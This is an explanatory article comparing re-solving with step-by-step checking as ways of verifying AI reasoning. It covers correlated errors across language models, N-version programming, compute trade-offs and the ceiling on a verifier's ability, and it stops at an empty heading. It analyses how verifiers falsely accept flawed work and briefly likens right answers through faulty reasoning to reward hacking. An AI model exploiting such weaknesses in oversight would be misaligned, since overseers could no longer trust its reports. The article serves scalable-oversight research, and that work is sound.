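# Re-solving versus step-by-step checking as ways to verify AI reasoning

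## Two ways to check someone else's solution

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they give an answer. A teacher, an engineer, a second model or sometimes a small program then has to decide whether to accept the result. The checker can solve the problem again and see whether the two answers agree, or read the written work and judge whether each line follows from what came before it. On easy problems, both methods mostly lead to the same verdict. The verdicts differ when the written work reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning, and they can differ much more seriously when the checker could not have solved the problem alone.

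The *solver* is the person or model that wrote the solution, and the *verifier* is the person, model or program that decides whether to accept it. A solution is a series of *reasoning steps* ending in a *final answer*. Each step is a claim or calculation that rests on the problem and on earlier steps. A solution counts as correct here only if the final answer is right and every step holds. *False acceptance* means accepting a wrong solution, and *false rejection* means rejecting a correct one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of verifiers that learn from examples, calls these soundness and completeness errors, respectively. It argues that the two are rarely equally harmful, because a system that accepts a bad step builds on it, while a system that rejects a good one can often have the solver try again.

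### Three solutions to a counting problem

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. Sixteen numbers (6, 12, 18 and so on up to 96) are multiples of both, so the sum of 50 and 33 includes them twice, and one has to subtract them once. The correct count is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Suppose three solvers hand in the following:

- Solution A: (1) 50 numbers are divisible by 2. (2) 34 are divisible by 3. (3) 17 are divisible by both. (4) 50 + 34 − 17 = 67.
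- Solution B: (1) 50 numbers are divisible by 2. (2) 33 are divisible by 3. (3) So 50 + 33 = 83 are divisible by 2 or 3.
- Solution C: (1) 50 numbers are divisible by 2. (2) 33 are divisible by 3. (3) 16 are divisible by both. (4) 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

B makes the classic mistake of treating overlapping sets as disjoint and leaving out the intersection. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark built on deliberately flawed reasoning, lists this as a type of subtle error.

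Models do produce solutions like A, though its two cancelling errors may look contrived. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the ways in which a small model reached right answers through faulty reasoning. One category is numerical coincidence, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions, and found 24 with a correct final answer but a false step. Most of those false steps were side remarks, errors the model later repaired, or slips that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24.

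A's errors may matter in later problems. If the solver got 34 and 17 by rounding 33.3 and 16.7 up, the same habit will eventually give a wrong count. For the integers from 1 to 97, it gives 49 + 33 − 17 = 65, but the correct count is 64.

### What each verifier reads and returns

*Re-solving* takes the problem and the solver's final answer as input. The verifier solves the problem itself and accepts the solver's answer if the two match. It ignores the solver's steps, even when they are available. The output is only a verdict, perhaps with the verifier's own answer, so a rejection does not show where the solver went wrong.

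*Step-by-step checking* takes the problem and the whole written solution. Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as a function that receives a problem *x* and a sequence of steps τ₁, …, τₖ. It returns YES if the last step τₖ is a valid inference from *x* and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct, and NO otherwise. To check a full solution, one runs the function on the first step, then on the first two, and so on to the end. The verifier accepts the solution if every run returns YES. Otherwise, it rejects the solution and reports the first step that got a NO. The definition doesn't specify what the function should return after that first bad step, because there is no settled answer to what follows from a false premise.

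Step-by-step checking assumes that earlier steps are correct, which keeps each judgement small but allows a step to pass while stating something false. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that misquotes the population of Texas and then concludes, from the figures quoted, that Texas has more people than California. The conclusion is a valid step, and the error is in the misquoted figure, which Jacovi and colleagues have the verifier check separately against an outside source.

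The step-by-step verifier does not compare the final answer with anything outside the solution. Under Balcan and colleagues' definition, it also does not check whether the steps help solve the problem, so a list of true statements about even numbers would pass. To certify an answer, the verifier must therefore also confirm that the last step answers the original question.

In practice, verifiers often return a probability for each step instead of YES or NO, and their users have to decide how to combine these probabilities. Ought's programming tutorial *Checking reasoning steps* gives a language model a correct four-step solution to a problem about sharing cookies and asks whether each step is correct, assuming the previous ones are. The four probabilities multiply to 0.18, so a verifier that required a product above 0.5 would reject the solution. Longer solutions tend to score even lower.

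Applied to the three counts, the two strategies give these verdicts:

| Solution | Final answer | Re-solving, verifier gets 67 | Re-solving, verifier gets 66 | Step-by-step checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | accept | reject | reject at step 2 |
| B | 83 | reject | reject | reject at step 3 |
| C | 67 | accept | reject | accept |

A competent re-solving verifier judges B and C correctly but falsely accepts A. This is a defect only if the verdict is supposed to cover the working as well as the final answer, 67. The step-by-step verifier rejects A at step 2, where 34 should be 33. It would have accepted A's last line, since 50 + 34 − 17 does equal 67.

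Suppose the re-solving verifier counts 17 multiples of 6 instead of 16. It computes 50 + 33 − 17 = 66 and rejects all three solutions. C is a false rejection, while A is rejected correctly but for no good reason. The mismatch between 66 and 67 shows that somebody made a mistake, but not who. If the verifier had instead left out the overlap, as B's solver did, it would have gotten 83, accepted B and rejected C. This is a *shared error*, in which the solver and verifier reach the same wrong answer and their agreement looks like confirmation.

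A step-by-step verifier can also miscount the multiples of 6 and therefore falsely reject C. But it would reject C at step 3, so anyone who doubts the verdict can check that step by writing out 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 96.

In a mixed case, the verifier re-derives a single step and compares its result with the original. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) has a model redo each step from the earlier steps it depends on, without seeing the original step. The physics system in *Solver Agent* (2026) includes a verifier that attempts something similar by a different route.

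### Answer keys, substitution and voting

People use the word "verification" for several other procedures, and three of them are easy to confuse with re-solving.

A verifier that matches answers against a key doesn't have to solve the problem, because the correct answer comes from outside. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses three versions of this check: an exact comparison of text, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and a model that sees the true answer and the proposed one but none of the reasoning. With a key of 67, all three would accept A and C and reject B, just as a competent re-solving verifier does. In re-solving, however, the verifier produces the key itself, so the key is only as reliable as the verifier. Published keys have errors too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam,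 a well-known benchmark, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective.

Substitution means putting the proposed answer back into the problem. If the task is to find *y* with √(*y* − 1) = 4 and the solver offers 17, the verifier computes √16 = 4 and accepts the answer without solving the equation or reading the solution. This takes little computation and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it requires a problem with a condition that the answer can satisfy or fail. The counting problem has no such condition. A verifier could try to work backwards by hiding the "100" and asking which upper limit gives a count of 67, a method that Miao and colleagues attribute to earlier work by others. They object that a correct answer often does not determine the hidden information. This happens in the counting problem, where the limits 100 and 101 both give 67 because 101 is divisible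 by neither 2 nor 3.

Voting takes many solutions to the same problem and picks the most common final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) sampled 96 solutions per problem, took the majority answer and returned a random solution that had reached it. If the samples are A, B and C, 67 wins by two to one, and the procedure returns A half the time. Like re-solving, voting compares only final answers, but it chooses among solutions without a verifier judging any one of them.

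### Telling which strategy a verifier uses

A verifier given a full solution can still solve the problem itself and look only at the solution's last line, so its input doesn't show which method it uses. Its instructions are a better guide, though a model told to grade each step may do something else without saying so. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one prompt asks the model to provide its own solution before the verdict, and another asks it to grade step by step. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, go further and train a judge to solve the problem first.

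A more direct test is to alter the written reasoning, keep the final answer, and see whether the verifier's verdict changes. For example, changing 33 to 34 and 16 to 17 in solution C turns it into solution A. A verifier that re-solves the problem will accept both versions because the answer is still 67, while one that checks steps should accept the original and reject the altered copy. Changing the answer wouldn't distinguish the two verifiers, since both would reject solution C if its last line read 68.

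The alteration must introduce a real error, and a harmless rewording should serve as a control, because a verifier that changes its verdict over a paraphrase is reacting to style. An unchanged verdict could mean that the verifier re-solved the problem, that it read every step but missed the planted error, or that it accepts whatever it sees. It helps to plant errors that the same verifier can spot when shown the step in isolation. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran a test of this form on question answering, with paraphrases as the control. One model, DeepSeek-R1, hardly reacted to corrupted reasoning, possibly because it reconstructs the support for an answer on its own.

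### Why an overseer cares

*Outcome supervision* means training or judging a model by its final answer only. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes this as a setting where the learner can see every step that led to a result but gets evidence about whether a step was valid only through the result. Solvers A and C would earn the same reward. The method is attractive because grading is cheap where problems have short, checkable answers that a program can grade. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) graded this way for part of *Let's Verify Step by Step* and acknowledge that it misgrades solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning.

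*Process supervision* means training or judging a model by the correctness of its individual steps. Under it, Solver A would lose credit at step 2. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Process supervision requires feedback on individual steps, but the verifier can arrive at that feedback in any way. The people who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues had a *reference solution*, a solution used as the standard for grading. A labeller with a reference can mark a step wrong because it differs from the reference, without checking whether it follows from the earlier steps. Step labels alone therefore do not prove that anyone did step-by-step checking.

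*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work the supervisor could not do unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes this definition alongside an older one, which is about making good use of limited human oversight. Overseers who are only short of time, as in the older definition, can re-solve a sample of the problems, but overseers who lack the ability cannot re-solve any of the ones that matter.

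The choice of strategy matters because an overseer will normally test a verifier on problems with known answers, which tend to be problems that good verifiers can solve. A verifier that re-solves may do very well on these, but its score then measures its skill as a solver and gives little reason to trust it on problems beyond that skill. Step-by-step checking requires judging whether each line follows from earlier ones, and a verifier may be able to do this for a solution it could never have found. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, judging it means finding its first mistake.

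The overseer may also care about the reasoning for its own sake. Yeadon and colleagues liken reaching a right answer through faulty working to reward hacking, in which a model produces an acceptable output by a process that nobody would have approved. A verifier that re-solves the problem, even one that solves it well, will pass such work whenever the answer is correct.

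## When an independent second solution is good evidence

A second solution can be excellent evidence for a user who needs only the right answer and is not harmed by flawed working. Its value depends on how often the solver and the verifier are both right, compared with how often they make the same mistake.

### How much agreement proves

A re-solving verifier can arrive at the solver's answer in two ways. Either both are right, or both have made a shared error. The chance that an agreed answer is correct is therefore

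P(correct given agreement) = P(both right) / [P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer)]

Suppose a solver and a verifier are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If each problem has ten equally likely wrong answers, two wrong answers match one time in ten, so the solver and verifier agree on a wrong answer in 0.4% of cases. When they agree, the answer is therefore right 0.64 / 0.644 = 99.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the solver alone.

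Problems differ in difficulty, though, and that is enough to make the two parties' errors correlated. Suppose six problems in ten are easy and both parties always solve them, while on the other four each party independently has a 50% chance of being right. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but now both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% of cases and both are right in 70%. Suppose also that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so that when both parties are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. They then give the same wrong answer in 6% of cases, and an answer they agree on is correct with probability 0.70 / 0.76 = 92%.

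The share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen about thirteenfold, from 0.6% to 7.9%, even though neither party has become less accurate. The two also agree more often, in 76% of cases instead of 64%, so an overseer would be wrong to take a high rate of agreement as a good sign. Agreed answers are right 92% of the time on average, but they are always right on the easy problems and right only 62.5% of the time on the hard ones.

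The table keeps both parties at 80% accuracy and varies the rest.

| Assumption about errors | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Correct given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ten wrong answers | 64% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Independent, three wrong answers | 64% | 1.3% | 98.0% |
| Independent, yes-or-no question | 64% | 4% | 94.1% |
| Both wrong 10% of the time, matching in 60% of those cases | 70% | 6% | 92.1% |
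| Identical errors every time | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the last row the verifier accepts everything, and its agreement adds nothing to what the solver's record already showed.

Disagreement does not establish that the solver was wrong. In the independent case with ten wrong answers, the two parties disagree on about 36% of problems, and the solver is right in 45% of those disagreements, so discarding every mismatch throws out many correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that agreement between two judges cannot, by logic alone, show that either is right. The percentages above depend on assumed error rates, which an overseer has to get from another source.

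### When re-solving is adequate

Re-solving works well if the verifier can solve the problem and rarely makes the same errors as the original solver, the problem has one final answer to compare, and the user cares only about that answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) used a verifier that could solve the problem itself. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, which was to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran every program on a million random test cases, far too many to work out by hand, and graded the outputs against those of a twenty-eighth program, which they called the gold program. This large-scale re-solving was credible because the gold program had already come through several million test cases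 in an earlier project and a line-by-line review. Knight and Leveson still conceded that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs.

A less able verifier can still be useful if its errors are independent of the solver's. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the verifier is right half the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, an answer they agree on would be correct 97.6% of the time. However, the verifier would also reject half of all correct solutions. On a problem the verifier cannot solve at all, any agreement means both gave the same wrong answer.

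Re-solving needs a problem with one comparable answer, a requirement that is easy to overlook. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values of four variables, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, satisfying six conditions. Every condition holds whenever *d* is true, whatever the other three values are, so the puzzle has eight correct answers. Two perfect solvers that picked among them at random would match one time in eight, so re-solving would reject seven out of eight correct solutions. Substituting the solver's values into the six conditions would immediately show whether they are correct. Numerical answers cause a milder form of this problem. In a trial before Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that did the same arithmetic in a different order got slightly different results, and some appeared to have failed.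 Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers a function that compared numbers only to a limited precision.

Proofs fail the last condition completely. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, reproduce a sixteen-step version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Its final line is just the statement the solver was asked to prove. A hopeless attempt would end with the same line, so the verifier learns nothing by comparing last lines. The condition also fails when the user wants a method to reuse, as with the solver who rounded up and happened to get 67.

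It is harder to establish whether two solvers share errors, because nobody can tell by looking at a problem which mistakes both will make.

### Shared errors in independently written programs

In *N-version programming*, engineers have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and let a vote decide the output. They can also test two versions by comparing their outputs, without working out the right output by hand. The standard reliability calculation assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

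Knight and Leveson's students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of them. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

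Some of the common faults came from the same gap in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Separate training did not prevent common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

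Their count includes every case in which programs failed on the same input, whether or not they produced the same wrong output. It therefore measures how often two programs are both wrong, but not how often their wrong answers match.

Their tables also provide evidence in favour of re-solving. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13. So when one program failed, a second had only about a 2% chance of failing with it. Comparing their outputs would have exposed the other 98% of failures, even though the assumption of independence was off by a factor of ten. (One poor program accounts for half of all the failures. Without it, the figure would still be at least 96%.) Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may work, but less well than the theory predicts, and that their result covers one application.

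Proponents of the technique criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Testing may not be able to settle the dispute for systems where lives depend on extreme reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at that level.

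The idea used to be limited to safety-critical engineering because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. The same drop in cost makes re-solving attractive for any kind of problem, but the extra solutions come from models trained on much of the same text.

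### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had missed. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for company and size.

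Agreement between models can be weaker evidence on questions that need specialised knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the worked example, raising the match rate from 60% to 87% lowers the reliability of agreement from 92% to 89%. Adding more models may help little. On the same benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

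The other quantity in the formula is how often both parties are wrong at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity that applies to any two sources of error. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

With two error rates of 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the 10% in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of 0.375. Measured correlations are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports averages of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions across 15 models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine model judges is 0.39. Together, those judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about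 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Agreement between two answers is much weaker evidence when both come from the same model than when they come from different models. Among models of similar accuracy, Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between separate samples from one model and 0.42 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimation, reports a similar gap, 0.91 against 0.59. If a model is 80% accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.80, two attempts are both wrong 17% of the time. Even if the wrong answers matched in only 60% of those cases, agreement would be right 88% of the time. Agreement among one model's samples is still some evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds a positive rank correlation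 between the level of agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve settings tested, but never above 0.6.

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which probably understate how often models fail together on open problems. When Chen gave a pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When the options were removed, every model missed the same ten questions. A model that doesn't know the answer has a fair chance of guessing it from the options, and in a large pool some model usually does. Open questions also allow more ways to be wrong, so two wrong answers should match less often, but the studies do not show how far this makes up for the extra joint failures. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's largest pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same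 17 wrong, so no second solver from that pool could have confirmed a right answer to any of them.

An overseer can select models for diversity to some extent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reduction ranged from a slight 0.18 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to a useful 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups also got 1.2 fewer questions per 100 right and left 5.5 more without a majority answer, so part of the reduction in wrong answers came from reaching a majority less often.

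Some shared errors can also be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The shared-error rate must therefore be at least as high as the rate at which this happens. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while the minimum the test could guarantee was between 2% and 11%. The test missed the other errors because it cannot distinguish models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from models that are right. The models gave only yes-or-no verdicts with no reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about models that work through a problem.

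### Choosing a verifier unlike the solver

If shared errors are the weakness, the obvious remedy is a verifier that differs from the solver. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic and Sudoku to graduate science. All 37 models acted as solvers, and most of the verification results come from the 21 that had been through post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length. To compare pairs, Lu and colleagues defined

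verifier gain = verifier precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which for a re-solving verifier is P(correct given agreement). If a solver keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted solutions approaches the verifier's precision as the limit on attempts is removed. The gain is this precision minus the accuracy of the solver's first attempt. In the worked example, the gain is 19 points with independent errors and 12 with shared ones. It is zero if the verifier repeats every error the solver makes. Lu and colleagues compared the gain with the results of actual resampling for 144 solver–verifier pairs and found that it tracked the real improvement better as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

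Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of other models in its family (such as Llama or Qwen models of different sizes), and largest when it checked those of models from other families. The main cause was false acceptance. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. False acceptance also rose with the similarity between the two models' written solutions, which Lu and colleagues measured by comparing numerical vectors computed from the texts. They suggest that the strongest models also gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while solving, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models,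 but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The verifiers in this experiment almost certainly saw the solver's working, so the results don't separate re-solving from step-by-step checking. The main text describes the verifier's input as the problem and the "solver answer", which could mean the final answer alone. But the verifier's prompt, given in the appendix, includes a slot for the solver's response and a question about whether the reasoning is sound, and the solver had been told to reason step by step. The experiment does show that a verifier similar to the solver accepts more of the solver's mistakes, even when it can see the working.

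Some of the advantage of checking across model families may also come from which solvers the averages include. A strong model makes few errors, mostly on the hardest problems, so checking its own work can improve its results only a little. When it checks solutions from other families, some of the solvers are much weaker, so there are more errors to catch.

Gorbett and colleagues separated accuracy from correlation and found much less benefit in pairing models from different families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, by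 the identity above, part of the joint-failure rate is the product of the two error rates, which a change of family does not affect. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families. Probes judging short claims are very different from models writing out solutions, so these results do not refute Lu and colleagues. They do suggest that an overseer should not accept a less accurate verifier merely because another company made it.

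The subject also matters. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, and small gains where the answer depends on specialised facts. They point out that confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. A verifier that doesn't know the fact can't check it, whether or not it can read the solver's working.

### Solving again or checking, at the same cost

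Even a good verifier costs something, and the same computing budget could pay for more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses. One was voting, which amounts to having the same model re-solve the problem many times. The other used a model that reads a full solution, writes out a critique and gives a yes-or-no verdict. This is closer to step-by-step checking than to re-solving, though the verdict covers the solution as a whole. With *S* solutions, *V* critiques of each, and critiques λ times as long as solutions, the cost in units of one solution is

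*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

Singhi and colleagues' trained verifier wrote critiques up to twice as long as a solution. At that length, checking eight solutions 32 times each takes as much compute as generating 8 × (1 + 64) = 520 solutions and taking a vote among them. Earlier studies had compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, which left out the compute used for checking.

With a small Llama model on competition mathematics, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern held for a larger Llama model, a Qwen model, and QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length. With QwQ-32B, the verifier needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5%. These were modest models even in 2025, and the exact ratios will not carry over to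 current ones. The ratios also depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. An untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation as a trained one to reach the same accuracy.

Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. By then the most common answer is stable, so if it is wrong, more samples won't correct it. A verifier that reads the working can pick out a correct solution even if few samples reached it. Its advantage was therefore largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of the mathematics set. On the AIME, a harder competition, it was almost twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times the computation.

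Gupta and colleagues compared re-solving with checking steps more directly. In their system, Theoria, one model rewrites a solver's answer as a chain of small steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Other models judge the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines. They ran it three times on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the strongest configuration, built from open models of 14 and 20 billion parameters, Theoria certified 105 of the 300 attempts (35% coverage), and 92 of those answers matched the key (87.6% precision). The solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time.

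Theoria generates about 45,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, enough for the solver to write about eight solutions. Gupta and colleagues therefore sampled eight solutions and accepted an answer only if all eight agreed. This is a strict form of re-solving, but the solver and its seven verifiers are the same model. It also accepted 35% of the questions, and 29 of those 35 answers were right, a precision of 82.9%. Theoria's precision was 4.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. The experiment is too small to show which method is better or that they are equally good.

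Comparing only output tokens favors Theoria, because its judges also read a lot of text. If input tokens count too, Theoria's total is enough for 19 solutions. Voting over those solutions covered 47% of the questions with 85.1% precision when it ignored samples that gave no answer and accepted an answer only if all the others agreed. With 30 solutions, using about one and a half times Theoria's total tokens, the same rule reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage, better than Theoria on both measures.

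On other benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues could compare Theoria only with the unaided solver, because voting on free-form answers requires first deciding which expressions are equivalent. On the 2025 AIME, 94.7% of the answers Theoria certified were correct, compared with 48.9% of the solver's answers overall, but Theoria certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where the unaided solver was 96.7% accurate, certification raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and left 13% of attempts unanswered.

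Much of the coverage was lost to technical failures rather than to judges finding errors. On GPQA, 112 of the 300 attempts ended in an execution error, usually because a model got stuck. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 52 of 88 completed cases ended with an invalid chain that no judge saw. A more robust system might certify more answers for the same money, so the comparison with voting partly reflects how this one system was engineered.

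Unlike voting, Theoria provides a chain of reasoning with each certified answer. Gupta and colleagues tested these chains by giving them to two outside models, one from the GPT family and one from the Claude family, without the answer key. The auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the 105 chains, depending on how their verdicts were combined, well below the 87.6% whose answers matched the key. The auditor that read all 105 found unsupported steps in 20 and incorrect steps in 14. In 25 cases, it rejected the argument for a correct answer. Those rejections may not matter to someone who needs only the answers, but they affect about a quarter of the chains for someone who needs the reasoning.

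The audit has its own weaknesses. No human expert or proof checker examined the disputed chains, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were correct. The auditors saw shortened chains that left out some intermediate results, so they may have reported gaps that the full chains filled. The second auditor finished only 57 chains. Smaller open models accepted 89–94% of the same chains, and their agreement about which ones to reject was barely above chance. The certified answers came from just 47 different questions. Gupta and colleagues also used a model to score Theoria's free-form answers but scored the votes by option letter. They propose translating some of the problems into Lean, a programming language whose proof checker accepts a proof only if every inference obeys fixed rules. This would give them a reference independent of another model's judgement, provided someone also checks that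 each formal statement matches the original problem.

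## Why re-solving fails on problems the verifier cannot solve

When a re-solving verifier cannot solve a problem, its own answer is almost always wrong, so a correct solution fails the comparison. Comparing more carefully does not help, because the mistake is already in the verifier's answer.

### The ability ceiling

The argument looks at one problem at a time and assumes that the problem has a single correct answer:

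1. A re-solving verifier accepts a solution only if its own answer matches the solver's.
2. It therefore accepts a correct solution only if it finds the correct answer itself.
3. If it works without looking at the solution, its chance of finding that answer is its *solve rate*, the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed.
4. On a problem beyond the verifier's ability, the solve rate is close to zero.

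When a verifier re-solves a problem it cannot solve, it rejects nearly every correct solution because its own answer is wrong. It also rejects most wrong solutions, since two wrong answers usually differ. Its verdict therefore depends very little on whether the solution is correct.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier 2% of the time, and that when both are wrong, their answers match in 5% of cases. The verifier accepts a correct answer in 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% of all cases and a wrong one in 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 1.96%. An accepted answer is therefore right 1.2 / 3.16 = 38% of the time, compared with 60% before checking. An overseer who kept only the accepted answers would also discard 98% of the correct solutions.

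The next table varies the verifier's solve rate and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Verifier's solve rate | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.0% | 99% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 97% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.0% | 88% | 56% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 61% | 60% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.9% | 38% | 61% |
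| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 61% |

As the verifier's solve rate falls, it starts rejecting correct solutions long before the answers it accepts become unreliable. At a solve rate of 20%, it rejects four out of five correct solutions, but 88% of the answers it accepts are right.

To find where acceptance stops being evidence, let *q* be the verifier's solve rate and *m* the chance that two wrong answers match. The verifier accepts a share *q* of correct solutions and a share (1 − *q*)*m* of wrong ones. Acceptance counts in a solution's favour only if the first share is larger, which means

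*q* > *m* / (1 + *m*)

This condition does not depend on the solver's accuracy. If the solver's and verifier's answers match 5% of the time when both are wrong, the verifier needs a solve rate of about 4.8% to meet the condition. If they match 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found for models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, it needs 37.5%. A verifier with a 2% solve rate and a 60% match rate would accept about a quarter of all answers, and only 5% of those would be right.

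An average over many problems can hide this failure. Suppose an overseer tests a verifier on 1,000 problems. On 900 of them, the solver and verifier are each independently right 95% of the time. The other 100 are like the problem in the worked example. The verifier accepts about 816 answers, and 99.7% of them are right. Only about three of the accepted answers come from the hard problems, so the overseer would be unlikely to notice that most of those three are probably wrong.

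### Grading questions the verifier got wrong

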